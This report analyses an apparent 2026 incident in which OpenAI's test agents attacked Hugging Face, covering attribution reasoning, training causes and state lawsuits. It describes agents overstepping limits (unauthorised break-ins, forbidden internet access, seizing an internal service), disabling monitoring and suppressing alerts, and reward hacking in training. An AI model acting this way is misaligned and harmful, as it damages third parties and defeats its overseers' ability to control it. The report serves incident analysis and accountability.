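An example with invented numbers shows how easily an investigator could have gone wrong in mid-July. Suppose the investigator starts by giving espionage a probability of 45%, crime for money 45%, and an AI agent that nobody told to attack 10%. The first clue is that the intruder took private data without demanding a ransom. The investigator expects this in 60% of espionage cases, 10% of criminal cases and 90% of cases involving an undirected agent.

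To update the probabilities, the investigator multiplies each one by the matching likelihood:

Espionage: 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.270

Crime: 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045

Undirected agent: 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.090

These add up to 0.405, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. Espionage is now the most likely motive, at 0.270 ÷ 0.405, or about 67%. The next clue is that all the targets relate to a single benchmark, which would be odd for a spy or a thief but normal for an agent taking a test.

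| | Espionage | Crime | Undirected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Likelihood of data taken without a ransom demand | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability after this clue | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| Likelihood of targets that concern one benchmark | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Probability after both clues | 15% | 3% | 82% |

Now suppose that the investigator doesn't consider an undirected agent and starts with 50% each for espionage and crime. The missing ransom demand raises the probability of espionage to 86%. The benchmark clue is equally unlikely under both explanations, so the investigator remains 86% sure of espionage, while the fuller calculation gives it 15%. Further clues of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake, because they wouldn't favour crime over espionage either.

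The investigator could still notice that something was wrong, because the two explanations together gave the observed clues a probability of only 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0175, or less than 2%. When every explanation on a list makes the evidence very unlikely, the list is probably too short. If the investigator gave the missing explanation, an undirected agent, a starting probability of even 1% and divided the rest equally between the other two, both clues together would raise it to 29%, enough to justify calling the AI companies.

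In the actual intrusion, the agents took source code and credentials as well as benchmark files, so the second clue should count for less than it does here. The two clues also may not be independent.

Few investigators would have started as high as 10% before July 2026. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, but it has since found more misbehaviour among its agents. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that agents deployed inside OpenAI were able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Irregular, an AI security company, found in 2026 that agents given ordinary tasks sometimes acted against security defences.

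An investigator who finds a disabled detector or a suppressed alert should therefore check whether one of the organisation's own agents did it before blaming a hostile outsider. The agent may have treated the defence as an obstacle to its work. The damage would be no smaller, but the organisation would then need to restrict the agent rather than hunt for an intruder.

A government or company caught in somebody else's network could use the same explanation as an excuse, claiming that an agent had exceeded its instructions. OpenAI's account is easier to believe because outsiders examined over a thousand transcripts and because Hugging Face had its own evidence. An operator that offered no supporting evidence would deserve much more suspicion.

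### Training, intention and responsibility

Knowing the agents' aim is not enough to establish why they went so far to achieve it, what OpenAI intended, or whether OpenAI is accountable for the damage. Each of these questions depends on different evidence.

OpenAI looks for the causes of the behaviour in training. One agent in training had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one training run that contributed to the research model. It had trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents. These qualities are useful in most jobs, but here they helped the agents organise a search for ways to cheat and keep it going.

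Impossible tasks seem to have brought out this tendency. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

The explanation is plausible, but it comes only from OpenAI, because Wijk and colleagues did not study the training. A rise in cheating during training does not prove that the rewards caused the attack, and OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed". Training was also not the whole cause, since OpenAI found in a later experiment that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

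OpenAI meant to measure how well its models could hack, and it calls their actions at Hugging Face "unintended". There is no good reason to doubt this, because the company had little to gain from the data and the agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says it has since stopped all work on the research model and delayed other training.

But a company can have warning of a result without intending it. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, the company found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later.

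OpenAI says that the leaders of its incident response did not understand at the time why the agents' communication mattered, and that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response. It already had AI systems that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that the current version of those systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, AI-based defence failed at OpenAI because the company had not turned it on. Hugging Face's own AI-based defence caught the same agents.

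State governments soon began asking whether OpenAI should be held responsible. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced on 3 August that 15 states were demanding an explanation from the company. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Both offices accused OpenAI of a lack of oversight, not of ordering an attack.

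California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

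California's case concerns what OpenAI knew, what precautions it took and what it told the public, so the state does not need to show that anyone at the company wanted to attack Hugging Face. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. The warnings from May to July support this claim, although a court may ask whether staff could have foreseen a break-in at another company, or only more trouble on OpenAI's own servers.

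Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also asking for up to two civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, one from each of the two OpenAI entities he has sued. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both entities, the penalties would come to $400,000, but the total would be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a violation.

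OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If the problem is that common, victims of other intrusions will also have to consider whether an agent acted without orders. His point is a weaker defence against the charge of foreseeability, because OpenAI could have expected a danger that every major laboratory had identified.
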